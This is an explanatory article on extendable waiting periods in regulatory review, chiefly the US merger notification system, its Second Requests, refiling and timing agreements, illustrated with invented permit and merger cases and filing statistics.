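# Waiting periods that the reviewer can extend, in merger control and regulatory review

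## How a waiting period works and who controls its clock

A waiting period is a time when someone who has announced an action may not carry it out, so that someone else can review it. Two large American companies that plan to merge must usually notify the government and then wait thirty days. An English homeowner who wants to fell a tree in a conservation area must give the council six weeks' notice. Similar waits apply to new federal regulations, water permits, new medicines and suspicious bank transfers. Some of these rules fix the length of the wait, while others let the reviewer extend, pause or restart it, so its length depends largely on how the reviewer uses that power.

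Some compulsory delays exist to give the person deciding time to think again. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (Grossmann, 2025) examines delays of this kind, in which nobody else reviews the decision and only the person waiting might change their mind.

### Why an action has to wait

Most law works in the opposite order. People act first, and courts deal with any harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors in choosing between lawsuits afterwards and regulation beforehand: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm in full, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. On those grounds, Shavell thought the law was right to directly regulate activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment and to leave ordinary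 accidents mainly to the courts.

The American merger law of 1976 rested on a plainer argument, that some actions are very hard to undo. Peter Rodino, one of the law's sponsors, compared separating two merged firms to "trying to unscramble an omelet". Congress had the example of El Paso Natural Gas, the sole supplier to California, which bought a pipeline company that wanted to sell gas there too. The Justice Department challenged the purchase after it had gone through. Baer (1996), who ran the competition bureau of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two agencies that review mergers, wrote that the government took seven years to win in the Supreme Court and ten more to separate the companies. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million for every year it kept the business. Baer also cited a study by a Professor Elzinga, who judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90 percent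 of the merger cases he examined. Only four came out well, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. The number of successful cases is small, and Baer had a programme to defend, but the evidence clearly favours stopping mergers before they close.

Advance notice alone does not solve this. In 1969 the FTC began requiring sixty days' notice of many large acquisitions, but it acknowledges in its own history of the period that none of its early notice programmes required companies to delay closing. The agency could know about a deal and still be too late to stop it, because the companies had every reason to close and no reason to hand over information quickly. A waiting period therefore combines notice with a ban on closing until the time is up.

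The ban is a burden even when the action is harmless, so some lawmakers limit where officials may impose one. Under *Directive 2006/123/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), the Services Directive, an EU country may require authorisation before a business starts providing a service only if no milder measure would work, in particular because a later inspection "would take place too late to be genuinely effective". *Licensing and Permitting*, a set of principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, similarly reserves advance approval for activities that could cause significant and irreversible damage and that regulators cannot manage once they are under way. The OECD also thinks that governments often require licences that fail this test, either out of caution or to collect information and revenue.

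### One permit under four rules

An invented case illustrates how the rules differ. Ines Moreau owns a disused brick warehouse and wants to replace it with flats. Her town requires notice of any demolition, and the notices go to a single officer who also handles shopfronts, scaffolding and loft conversions. He opens Moreau's file on day 25 and finds an old insurance map suggesting that the building has an iron frame of a kind that hardly survives elsewhere in the county. Only an engineer could confirm this, and the engineer cannot come for three weeks.

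Suppose the town uses a fixed window of thirty days, meaning a waiting period whose length the reviewer cannot change. The officer has five days left and no engineer. He can use whatever power he has to forbid the demolition, with only a map as evidence, or he can let it proceed. If he lets it proceed, Moreau may start on day 31, just as she could have if he had never reviewed it.

The officer could instead have an extendable clock, meaning a waiting period that the reviewer can lengthen, pause or restart. In the town's mild version, he may add thirty days, once, if he writes to Moreau with his reasons before day 30. He does so, the engineer visits on day 46, and the officer decides on day 55 with the engineer's report. If the visit had raised a second question, he would still have had to decide by day 60.

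Stopping the clock also extends a waiting period. Here the officer cannot add days, but he can pause the count until the applicant supplies information. On day 25 he asks Moreau for a structural survey, which arrives forty days later. The count then resumes at 25. Moreau will wait seventy days in all, but the officer gains no reading time, since only five days remain once the survey arrives. The length of the pause depends partly on Moreau, so she has a reason to be quick. It also depends on the officer, who can decide that the survey is incomplete and keep the clock stopped.

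Under the last rule, the warehouse stays up until the officer approves. This is the ordinary licence, which the OECD describes as a "go or don't go" process. The town may have promised an answer within thirty days, but missing that deadline changes nothing, even if the officer still hasn't answered by day 300. The officer can keep the building standing without refusing permission or giving a reason that Moreau could appeal against.

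### Five features of a clock

Moreau's four rules and the real rules in later sections differ in starting length, trigger, cap, default outcome, and who bears the burden of delay.

The starting length is the wait that applies if nobody intervenes. The stated number of days can mislead because somebody has to decide when the count begins. Under the Services Directive, the period begins only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. In Boston, where owners must apply before they demolish certain buildings, staff have ten days to give a first answer, but according to the City of Boston, those days begin when the staff themselves mark the application as complete. A wait can also end early. In England, a tree owner may start work before the six weeks are up if the council says it has no objection, according to East Suffolk Council's *Trees in conservation areas*. The tree rule is therefore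 not quite a fixed window, although the council can only shorten the wait.

A trigger is the condition a reviewer must meet before it can extend the waiting period. Sometimes the reviewer only has to want more time. The United Kingdom's *Provision of Services Regulations 2009*, which implemented the Services Directive, require more. An authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, when the complexity of the issue justifies it, and must tell the applicant the reasons and the new length before the original period runs out. Complexity is the only ground in the text, so an authority that is merely behind with its work has no obvious right to an extension.

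The cap is the longest total delay the rules allow. For Moreau it was sixty days under the single extension, but there was no cap under the stopped clock, since the officer could keep asking for papers. A cap may still be weak in practice if nothing happens when the reviewer overruns it. Mastrodimos (2023) reports that US federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Those deadlines cover many kinds of agency work besides reviews of private applications, so the figure is limited evidence about permits, but it does suggest that a statutory deadline alone will not bring about a decision.

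If the reviewer has not acted when the waiting period ends, the action either proceeds or stays blocked by default. European lawyers discuss this as administrative silence. *The Sound of Silence in European Administrative Law*, by Dragos, Kovač and Tolsma, distinguishes laws that treat silence as approval from laws that treat it as a refusal, which the applicant can then challenge, and notes that no legal system relies on only one of the two. Under the English tree rule, the owner may cut the tree if the council does not protect it with a preservation order within six weeks, according to Greater Cambridge Planning's *S211 Notifications Process*. Poland now has a similar rule, described in Gov.pl's *Silent Approval Procedure*, under which certain applications succeed automatically if the authority neither decides nor objects in time.

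Romanian practice has drifted far from the statutory default. A 2003 ordinance made approval by silence the general rule, with exceptions for areas such as nuclear activities, firearms and national security. The OECD's *In-depth assessment of the business licensing system* reviewed 502 Romanian licences and found that the law expressly provided for approval by silence in 2 percent of them. For 69.3 percent, an applicant who heard nothing could not start work, and for 26 percent the consequence of silence was unspecified. Loose drafting is part of the reason, as are the courts' frequent rulings that silence was not approval.

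In Vermont, a zoning application can be approved by default if the board does not decide in time. The state's courts understand this as a remedy for indecision and for officials who delay through neglect or on purpose. But the law firm DRM, which has collected the rulings, notes that the courts apply it sparingly because it can "grant permits wholly at odds with the zoning ordinance". Approval by default protects applicants from a slow reviewer, but it harms neighbours if the reviewer would have refused the application.

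Posner and Gersen (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, point out that the timing of a law determines how its costs and benefits fall on different private groups, citizens and officials. The same is true of a permit. Each week of waiting costs Moreau interest on an empty building, while the officer draws the same salary on day 30 and day 300. The people who would miss the warehouse lose nothing by waiting. The merger cases show that changing who gains or loses from delay can change how people behave. When the government had to sue after a merger was complete, delay earned El Paso money, so the company had no reason to hurry. Congress later tied the longer merger wait to the companies' own delivery of documents, and Baer credited that link for a degree of cooperation that investigators had rarely seen when a deal was already done.

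### What one reviewer can get through

Reviewer capacity is the number of cases a reviewer can examine properly in a given time. Moreau's officer did not open her file until day 25 because he had other files, and a different clock would not have given him more hours. A tight deadline mostly shifts hours from some cases to others. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008), Gersen and O'Connell used data on American federal agencies and found that deadlines speed them up only modestly. They argue that agencies meet deadlines partly by taking time from work that has none, and that decisions made under deadlines can be worse. Agencies under a deadline were also more likely to issue interim final rules, which skip the usual public comment beforehand. Shortening a waiting period without hiring more reviewers would probably have similar effects.

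Reviewers cope through triage, a quick first look that decides which cases get a long review. Under Boston's demolition rule, staff use five written criteria to decide within the ten days whether each building is "significant" or "not significant", and only significant buildings go on to a public hearing. According to the Boston Landmarks Commission's *Article 85 Demolition Delay Requirements* (2022), the commission can impose a ninety-day delay at the hearing if it finds that preserving the building would serve the public interest better than demolition. The commission holds these hearings on the second or fourth Tuesday of the month, and it warns applicants in its instructions that the hearing "usually needs to be rescheduled".

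Sorting can also happen before anybody applies. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, contrast specific permits, for which an agency investigates one applicant's plans in detail, with general permits, for which the agency describes a category of activity in advance and lets people whose activity fits it go ahead. A general permit saves the reviewer from examining thousands of near-identical applications, but it also means that nobody looks closely at an unusual case that fits the category but is still dangerous.

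Anyone designing a waiting period has to choose between giving every action the same delay and starting with a short delay that grows when the reviewer is suspicious or overloaded. Everyone can plan around a uniform delay, and an official cannot use it to punish an applicant he dislikes or to kill a project by sitting on it. But it is bound to be too long for most cases and too short for hard ones like Moreau's warehouse. A delay that grows gives the extra time to doubtful cases. This works only if the first review is good enough to raise the doubt, and an applicant with something to hide will try to make the file look routine.

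A reviewer can extend a waiting period because it suspects a problem with the case or because it has too many cases to review. It can put a suspicion in writing for the applicant to contest, but an extension for overload makes the applicant wait longer because of other people's applications. Extensions for overload may still keep cases from going through unread, and a reviewer that can extend only on suspicion has an incentive to find grounds for suspicion when its caseload is heavy.

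The choice matters more when software does the acting. A program that sends payments, edits a company's code or files applications can take more actions in a minute than a person can read in a week. If each action waits an hour and then proceeds by default, nearly all of them will go through without anyone having looked. If each one waits for a person's approval, the queue will grow for as long as the program runs, and reviewers will be tempted to approve without reading. A short delay that lengthens for the few odd-looking actions seems better, but the first check would have to be about as fast as the program, so in practice another program would have to do it. If the delay also grows with the length of the queue, whoever runs the first program can make everyone else wait longer by submitting more actions.

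## The thirty-day US merger wait and the Second Request

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must wait thirty days before completing it, and a few must wait much longer. During those thirty days, either the FTC or the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice can send a Second Request, a demand for further documents and data. The companies must then wait until they have answered it, and for up to thirty days after that. Congress created this system in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976.

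### Why Congress wanted a wait

Anticompetitive mergers had been illegal since 1914, but according to the FTC, some companies hurried to close before officials noticed, in what lawyers called "midnight deals". Baer's speech for the FTC cites a study of the years 1956 to 1971, when the government filed 167 merger challenges. It asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps the companies apart while the case goes on, in only 50 of them. Baer took this to mean that officials had learned of the other mergers too late. Weak cases probably do not explain most of the 117 challenges without a request, because the government eventually won about 90 percent of its merger cases in roughly the same period, though officials may sometimes have had other reasons for not asking, such as thin evidence at the start.

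Even when an agency could prove that a completed merger was unlawful, the courts' traditional rules on remedies often ruled out breaking it up, according to the Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal 2025. El Paso did eventually have to sell. But in a speech to the House on 2 August 1976 (Congressional Record, *Antitrust Premerger Notification Act*, 1976), Rodino said that only the first of what he counted as six trips to the Supreme Court had settled whether the merger was legal, and that the other five dealt with the procedure for undoing it. El Paso had thirty lawyers against the government's one.

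The antitrust agencies had wanted the power to freeze a merger until a court ruled on whether it was legal. The bill that Hart and Scott introduced in 1975 would have let the government do this by certifying to the court that the public interest required it. The Antitrust Division called this automatic stay "crucial to an effective enforcement program". According to *Premerger Notification*, a 1979 article by Latimer, an antitrust lawyer who thought the new system a bureaucratic mess, the sponsors gave up the stay after President Ford's administration opposed it and several senators filibustered. The government got only an early hearing on a preliminary injunction. As a result, when the waiting period runs out, the merger may go ahead unless the government has persuaded a judge to stop it.

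Ford signed the Act on 30 September 1976. The next day Lipton (1976), a merger lawyer, sent clients a memo noting that the notification provisions would not apply for another 150 days, long enough to finish most acquisitions. The memo ended, "Now is the time to act on any contemplated deals." The FTC's detailed rules did not take effect until September 1978, so companies had almost two years instead.

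### From filing to closing

Section 18a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets out who must file, based mainly on the value of what the buyer would hold in the target after the deal. The statutory threshold is $50 million, but the FTC adjusts it every year, and from 21 February 2025 it was $126.4 million. Above a second threshold of $200 million, also adjusted, companies of any size must file. Between the two, they must file only if one has at least about $100 million in sales or assets and the other at least about $10 million, before adjustment. Purchases of goods or property in the ordinary course of business are exempt, as are purchases of up to 10 percent of a company's voting shares purely as an investment. FTC analysis suggests that 15 to 20 percent of American deals are reportable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino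 Merger Review* (2026).

The thirty days normally start the day after both agencies have complete filings from both companies. The FTC can "bounce" an incomplete filing, which delays the start until the company fixes it. The wait ends at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on day thirty, or on the next business day if day thirty is a weekend or federal holiday. The companies receive no notice that it has ended.

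The first waiting period is only fifteen days for cash tender offers, in which the buyer offers the target's shareholders cash for their shares, and for some sales by bankrupt companies. The handbook chapter *After Responding to the Second Request* explains that the shorter period for bankruptcy sales covers only assets that a trustee sells separately, for example to raise money for creditors. A sale under a full plan of reorganisation has the ordinary thirty-day period.

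Either company may ask for early termination, which ends the wait before the thirty days are up. Both agencies must agree, and the FTC then publishes the decision. Publication can matter to the companies because the agencies otherwise keep filings confidential.

To extend the waiting period, an agency must send its Second Request before the first period ends. The test for sending one is easy to meet, because the agency may ask for anything "relevant to the proposed acquisition" and section 18a does not require it to tell the companies what it suspects. The British services rules, by contrast, require an authority to give its reasons for an extension.

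A Second Request stops the waiting period. Once the companies have substantially complied, a new period begins, and the agency has up to thirty more days to review the documents, or ten for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. Only a federal court can extend this period further. Moreau's town officer had just five days left when the survey arrived because his clock resumed instead of restarting.

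Until 2001 that new period was twenty days from the companies' answer. Congress lengthened it to thirty in amendments passed in December 2000, which also raised the main size threshold from $15 million to $50 million. The higher threshold presumably left the agencies with fewer notifications to read. In its copy of the U.S. Code's *Premerger notification and waiting period*, the FTC described the amendments as the first significant changes to the Act since 1976.

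### One deal, day by day

In a hypothetical deal, Carrow, which makes irrigation pumps, agrees to buy Tidewell, a smaller rival, for $600 million. Both companies file on Monday 2 March 2026, so the first period ends on Wednesday 1 April. The two agencies agree on 12 March that the FTC will investigate. Its staff spend the remaining twenty days phoning farmers and pump dealers, and several dealers tell them that only Carrow and Tidewell sell a pump powerful enough for large orchards. On the afternoon of 1 April the FTC issues a Second Request for price lists, sales records and executives' emails. Without that request, the companies could have closed the deal on 2 April.

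Carrow certifies on 15 June that it has substantially complied. Tidewell has two lawyers and an old computer system, and it does not certify until Thursday 13 August. The last thirty days begin only when both companies have complied, so Carrow's earlier certification does not shorten the wait. The thirtieth day is a Saturday, so the wait runs to Monday 14 September. By then the companies have waited 196 days and spent 134 of them answering the request. If both had finished by 1 June, the FTC would have had to decide by 1 July.

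| | Both comply by 1 June | Tidewell complies on 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies file | 2 March | 2 March |
| FTC issues the Second Request | 1 April | 1 April |
| Last thirty days begin | 1 June | 13 August |
| Wait ends | 1 July | 14 September |
| Total wait | 121 days | 196 days |

Once the FTC has sent its request, the companies can bring the deadline forward by answering quickly, and the agency cannot delay it by reading slowly. *After Responding to the Second Request* explains that certifying that they have complied puts the agency under a time limit, and that companies have to judge whether this helps them. Carrow might prefer to keep talking to officials about selling one of its factories, since officials with only thirty days left might decide to sue. Companies under investigation also often sign timing agreements, in which they promise not to close until a later date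 than the statute requires.

In a cash tender offer, the first period would end on 17 March, and the last ten days would start once Carrow had complied, even if Tidewell had not. If Carrow still complied on 15 June, the wait would end on 25 June. Without this rule, a target's managers could hold off an unwanted buyer by not answering the request.

If the FTC does nothing by 14 September, the companies may close the next day and have a year to do so. If they never certify compliance, their filing expires on 2 September 2027, eighteen months after they made it. That expiry is the closest thing the process has to a cap, and it burdens the companies, who would have to file and wait again.

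### What counts as an answer

Congress did not define substantial compliance. According to Baer of the FTC, Hart and Rodino both understood it as a standard of reasonableness, so a company need not hand over everything. The federal regulation *Statement of reasons for noncompliance* (eCFR) requires a company that cannot answer an item in full to explain why and describe what a complete answer would have contained.

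In theory a company could answer the Second Request incompletely, certify that it had complied, and wait out the thirty days. The agency can then ask a federal court to extend the wait, and the court must do so if it finds that the company has not substantially complied. A false certification can also bring a penalty. In November 2024 the Antitrust Division accused Amedisys, a home health company that UnitedHealth was buying for $3.3 billion, of falsely certifying that its answers to the Division were true and complete. The settlement included a $1.1 million penalty against Amedisys.

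Since the 2000 amendments, a company that thinks the agency has asked for too much can petition a senior official who is not directly responsible for reviewing the case. The company can argue that the request is unreasonably cumulative, unduly burdensome or duplicative, or that the company has already substantially complied. The agency must set deadlines for a quick answer. But the official works for the agency that sent the request, and the merger stays on hold in the meantime.

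The FTC had created a similar appeal in about 1994, and by October 1996 no company had used it. In the Act's first twenty years only one dispute over substantial compliance reached a federal court, and the FTC won. Baer thought this showed the problem was small. Another explanation is that a company in a hurry to close gains little from a dispute that might take longer than collecting the documents. Congress evidently doubted that the problem was small, since in 2000 it wrote the appeal into the statute and told both agencies to remove unnecessary burdens and report back within 180 days.

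The way an agency drafts its request also affects how long the companies take to comply. In the mid-1990s the FTC and the Justice Department adopted a common model for Second Requests. Baer credited the model with cutting the burden of producing documents by 40 percent, and reported that the time between request and compliance had fallen by 30 percent. These are an official's figures for his own programme, but they suggest that the agency has considerable control over a delay that formally depends on the companies.

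### What stops the companies from closing

Companies that close during the wait face a fine. The maximum was $10,000 a day in the original Act and, adjusted for inflation, $53,088 a day from January 2025. At that rate, if Carrow had ignored the Second Request and closed on 2 April, it would have owed at most about $8.8 million by 14 September, or 1.5 percent of the price. El Paso, with an estimated gain of $10 million a year, could have paid the original fine and still made money. In 1996 Baer described companies that had apparently closed early on purpose, after weighing the fine against the benefits, and warned that it could become "merely a cost of doing business".

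The ban also applies to companies that take control without formally closing. In January 2025, the FTC alleged that EP Energy had let its buyer, Verdun Oil, and Verdun's sister company run significant parts of its daily operations before the $1.4 billion deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million.

Once the waiting period ends, the agency needs a court order to stop the merger. In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) challenged Edwards Lifesciences' $945 million purchase of JenaValve. They were the only two companies with clinical trials under way for a device to treat a potentially fatal heart condition. After a hearing over several days, the court granted a preliminary injunction, and the companies dropped the deal. The FTC and the Department of Justice count 18 merger enforcement actions in fiscal 2025. Five were contested lawsuits, and in the other thirteen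 the companies settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it.

Critics have long complained that the agencies use the threat of delay to extract concessions they could not win in court. Baer accepted that there was "some leverage" but replied that companies could appeal against an unreasonable request and that the settlements dealt with real problems in well-defined markets. Neither argument fully answers the complaint, because an appeal takes time and the agency judges which problems are real. Still, it is hard to tell from the number of settlements how many were unwarranted, since a company with a weak case also has good reason to settle.

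If the agency lets the wait expire, it has not approved the merger. Under section 18a(i), a failure to act "shall not bar any proceeding or any action" over the same deal later. The Congressional Research Service notes that challenges to completed mergers are rare but possible, even for deals too small to notify. The Hepburn bill of 1908, an early proposal for advance notice, would have given companies some immunity after a year. Unlike an applicant under Poland's silent approval rule, an American company gets only the end of the ban on closing. The government can still challenge a harmful merger it missed, but by then separating the companies is as hard as it was before 1976. Baer told companies that they would generally know by the end of the wait whether they faced a challenge.

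### Which deals get the long review

Congress expected few filings. Rodino told the House that the bill would reach only about the 150 largest mergers a year, and the Senate committee's report forecast fewer than 100. The FTC's staff had predicted 650 to 750, but companies reported 861 transactions in fiscal 1979, the first full year. The final Act had slightly lower thresholds than Rodino's bill, which explains part of Congress's error. Latimer complained that spring of "an avalanche of largely meaningless paper". With so many filings, the agencies had to use the first thirty days mainly to pick out the mergers that needed closer review.

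In fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), companies reported 2,006 transactions to the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. The agencies could have issued a Second Request in 1,944 of them. The others included incomplete filings, deals that did not need reporting and notifications that the companies withdrew before the waiting period began. In 189 of the 1,944 cases (9.7 percent), the agencies agreed that one of them would investigate, a step they call clearance. They issued 41 Second Requests (2.1 percent), 20 from the FTC and 21 from the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

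| Value of the deal | Deals | Cleared for investigation | Second Requests | Share with a Second Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100–150 million | 61 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| $150–200 million | 286 | 13 | 4 | 1.4% |
| $200–300 million | 195 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| $300–500 million | 236 | 24 | 5 | 2.1% |
| $500 million–1 billion | 548 | 43 | 12 | 2.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 599 | 85 | 16 | 2.7% |
| Over $10 billion | 19 | 10 | 4 | 21.1% |

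The rate of Second Requests rises with the size of the deal, slowly up to $10 billion and then very sharply. Deals worth $1 billion or more were less than a third of the total but received 20 of the 41 requests. The sharp rise above $10 billion is based on only 19 deals, so another year could look quite different. The agencies did not investigate 1,755 of the deals, and their figures cannot show how many of those harmed competition.

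Size is also an imperfect guide to harm, because a small deal can create a monopoly in a small market. Baer made this argument in 1996 against proposals to exempt deals below $50 million. One of his examples was Automatic Data Processing's purchase of its only competitor in information systems for car salvage yards, which would not have had to be reported under such an exemption. Congress adopted the $50 million threshold four years later. The agencies can still sue over smaller deals, but they have to learn about them without a merger filing.

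Part of the thirty days can pass before either agency starts investigating. Until April 1995, the FTC and the Justice Department took more than 17 days on average to agree which of them would handle a merger that either wanted to investigate. New procedures cut this to about 10. Baer reported that the FTC's competition bureau then investigated a larger share of deals during the first period and issued 40 percent fewer Second Requests, because staff had time to resolve their doubts before the deadline. Other changes in those years may have helped. Some of the earlier requests had probably gone out because the staff ran out of time, and the companies that received them faced the same demand for information and the same extended wait as companies whose mergers looked dangerous. A buyer can sometimes avoid a Second Request by withdrawing its notification and filing again, which gives the staff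 another thirty days.

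## Refilings, timing agreements and the merger surge of 2021

Thirty days is often too short to examine a doubtful merger. A Second Request extends the wait, but the FTC estimates that one costs $4.3 million on average and adds 7.9 months to the process, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Merger Filing Update*. Officials and companies therefore often agree on extra time, through a refiling before a Second Request or a timing agreement after it. The agency cannot impose either arrangement, but it can make refusal unattractive.

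### Starting the thirty days again

Cohen & Gresser's *The FTC Giveth and the FTC Taketh Away* explains that lawyers had used refiling for years before the FTC wrote it into its rules in 2013. The FTC's *Tips on Withdrawing and Refiling an HSR Premerger Notification Filing* (2025) lists the current conditions for filings under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act. The buyer must withdraw before the first period ends and before either agency issues a Second Request, and it must file again within two business days. It pays no new fee the first time if the deal has not materially changed. The seller does not have to do anything.

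Carrow, the invented pump maker, filed on 2 March 2026, and the FTC's staff were still phoning dealers when the thirty-day waiting period ended on Wednesday 1 April. Suppose Carrow had withdrawn its filing that morning, before the Second Request arrived, and refiled on Friday 3 April. The new period's thirtieth day is a Sunday, so the wait would have lasted until Monday 4 May. The staff would have gained 33 days without sending Carrow any formal questions.

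If Carrow refiles and the staff's doubts disappear in April, it closes in May without a Second Request; otherwise, it has added a month to an investigation that would have happened anyway. Based on the FTC's average of 7.9 months, refiling shortens the expected wait only if it cuts the chance of a Second Request by about 14 percentage points or more. Cohen & Gresser say that officials given the extra time "occasionally" drop or narrow a Second Request, so refiling suits a buyer whose problem is small and easy to explain.

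The agencies also ask buyers to refile. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes, this is one of two ways the agencies can get more time, the other being a Second Request. It reports that requests for more time have become common as deals have multiplied and staffing has stayed fairly flat. An official who suggests on day 28 that a buyer refile can still issue a Second Request on day 30, so the buyer is under some pressure to agree.

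A buyer can refile without a fee only once, but it could in principle keep starting new waiting periods by paying each time, because the current tips restrict only free refiling. In 2005, before the 2013 rule, an FTC staff member told a lawyer by email that a company could withdraw and refile a second time if it paid again, and a third time without paying.

### Why companies agree to wait longer

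Companies can no longer refile for free after a Second Request. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, complained that its staff were "routinely at the mercy of the merging parties" for extensions of the statutory deadlines. The companies usually have their own reasons for granting extensions.

Companies sign timing agreements partly to reduce the cost of answering a Second Request, which requires a company to produce every relevant document it holds and could mean searching the files of hundreds of employees. In a timing agreement, the agency typically lets the company search only the files of named people, called custodians, and limits how many executives it will question under oath. The companies also get meetings with the senior officials who decide whether to sue. A company that refuses to sign can close the deal thirty days after it complies, but it has less to offer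 in exchange for a narrower search. Officials with thirty days left may also choose to sue on incomplete evidence rather than let the deal close.

The agreement can matter even more after the agency sues. In the model agreements that the Justice Department (DOJ) adopted in 2022 and 2026, the companies promise that if its Antitrust Division sues to block the deal, they will not close until the tenth day after a court's judgment, so the Division need not ask for a preliminary injunction. Companies agree to this because they want a shorter list of files to search. The Division now gets by contract much the same freeze that Hart and Scott failed to write into the law.

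UnitedHealth and Change Healthcare, a health technology company it was buying, signed a timing agreement in August 2021. According to PYMNTS's *DOJ Gets More Time in UnitedHealth, Change Mega Merger Review*, they promised not to close until 120 days after both had complied with the Second Request, unless the Division finished sooner. They also promised not to certify compliance before 15 September. Unless the Division finished early, they therefore could not close before 13 January 2022, more than nine months after the Second Request in late March. The second promise took away the companies' main way to hurry the agency, which is to comply quickly.

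### Ninety days, then sixty

The usual length of these promises has changed with each administration. Before the Biden years, a timing agreement often extended the wait after compliance to between 45 and 90 days, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). A model agreement that the Division published in November 2018 set 60 days, according to another note on JD Supra. The DOJ (2022) model set 90 days, and it became public only because Dale Collins, a law professor at Georgetown, obtained a copy through a freedom of information request. In practice, the Division sought promises to wait 180 days after compliance, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Implements Expedited Consideration Merger Review Process*.

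On 23 July 2026 the Division released a new model, DOJ (2026), which brought the wait back to sixty days and added an optional fast track.

| | July 2022 model | July 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest closing after both companies comply | 90 days | 60 days |
| Notice to the Division before closing | 10 days | 14 days |
| Fast track | None | Meeting within 21 days, answer within 14 more |
| People whose files each company searches | 20, plus up to 5 added later | Negotiated case by case |
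| Executives the Division may question under oath | 12 per company | Negotiated case by case |
| Evidence-gathering after a lawsuit begins | Companies must ask the court for at least 150 days | No minimum |

On the fast track, the companies first hand over only the documents and data that the Division thinks might decide the case. Once both have done so, the Division must offer a meeting with its senior officials within 21 days. Within 14 days of that meeting, it must tell the companies whether it will close the investigation, narrow the Second Request or continue with the request unchanged. If the Division had handled Carrow's deal and both companies had delivered this material by 1 May, the meeting would have come by 22 May and the answer by 5 June.

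If the answer was to continue, Carrow and Tidewell would still have had to comply in full and then wait sixty days. With Tidewell complying on 13 August, they could have closed on 12 October, compared with 11 November under the 2022 model and 15 September under the statute alone.

The Justice Department argued in *Justice Department Resumes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* that early attention to the decisive documents would save the companies money and the Antitrust Division staff time. Steptoe (2026), a law firm that compared the two models clause by clause, thinks companies have gained a possibly faster exit from review but lost predictability. The Division decides "in its sole discretion" which documents count as decisive, and the model does not limit how many it can request. The 21 days begin only when the slower company has finished, so a long list delays the companies without burdening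 the Division. Ballard Spahr adds that companies in earlier "quick looks" could abandon the talks, comply in full and close thirty days later. The 2026 model puts the fast track and the sixty-day promise in the same letter, so a company that takes the fast track also accepts the promise.

Sixty days is also a minimum. If a company is late with documents from people the Division adds to the search, every later date moves back by the same number of days. The closing date moves back in the same way if the companies cannot schedule all the interviews in time.

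An incomplete answer has a larger effect. Suppose that on 1 September the Division tells Tidewell that its sales records have gaps. Tidewell disagrees, the Division issues a formal notice a week later, and Tidewell supplies the missing records on 21 September. The sixty days restart from that date, which moves the earliest closing from 12 October to 20 November. Under the contract, the Division's notice is enough to restart the period unless Tidewell wins an appeal inside the department, whereas under the statute the agency would have had to persuade a federal court that Tidewell had not substantially complied.

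### How long investigations last

The agencies must keep merger investigations confidential, so nobody outside them knows how long every Second Request takes. Companies disclose many of the requests, often because securities law requires it. The law firm Akin has compiled data back to 1996 from these disclosures, court papers and the agencies' announcements.

Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026) reports an average length of 9.9 months for merger investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 with an agency announcement. For most of 2025 the average was above 12 months, peaking at 13.1 in the third quarter. Investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 without an official statement averaged 8.2 months, and the two groups together averaged 9.1. The Justice Department averaged 8.0 months and the FTC 10.4. Before 2015, the average was regularly under eight months.

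These figures run until the agency decides whether to challenge the deal, so they exclude any lawsuit. Their starting point is less clear. Akin says that slower preparation of filings in 2025 probably lengthened timelines that begin when companies announce or sign a deal, which suggests that some of its counts start well before the thirty-day waiting period. The averages are therefore longer than the waits the statute imposes.

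The sample is also small. Akin's chart of outcomes for the first half of 2026 covers only 16 investigations, so if three of them had lasted five months longer, the average would have been about a month higher. The agencies have so far announced outcomes for only 14 of their 41 Second Requests from fiscal 2025. These are probably the more serious cases, since an agency has little reason to publicise an investigation in which it found nothing.

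Akin, whose clients include merging companies, credits the Trump administration's efforts to speed up reviews. That may be partly right, but the July 2026 model came too late to affect these figures. Many of the investigations that ended in 2025 had begun under Biden, so the average included an old backlog. Once the backlog cleared, most of the remaining cases were recent, and the slowest of those were not yet counted because they had not finished. The agencies have also become more willing to settle. Seven of the 16 investigations ended in settlements and none in a lawsuit.

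Timing agreements probably explain some of the earlier rise. Waiting 180 days after compliance instead of 30 adds five months, roughly the difference between the pre-2015 and 2025 averages. But Akin's averages were already climbing in 2018, when the Justice Department promised faster reviews, so Biden-era demands cannot explain the whole increase.

### Twice as many filings

Companies reported 57 transactions to the FTC and DOJ in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and 575 in November 2021. The annual total rose from 1,637 in fiscal year 2020 to 3,520 in fiscal year 2021 (fiscal years begin in October), while the first waiting period stayed at thirty days. The agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* shows how they handled the extra filings.

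| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second Requests | Share with a Second Request | Early terminations granted | Early terminations requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 | 1,507 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 | 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 | 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 | 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 | 780 |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 | 858 |
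| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 | 911 |

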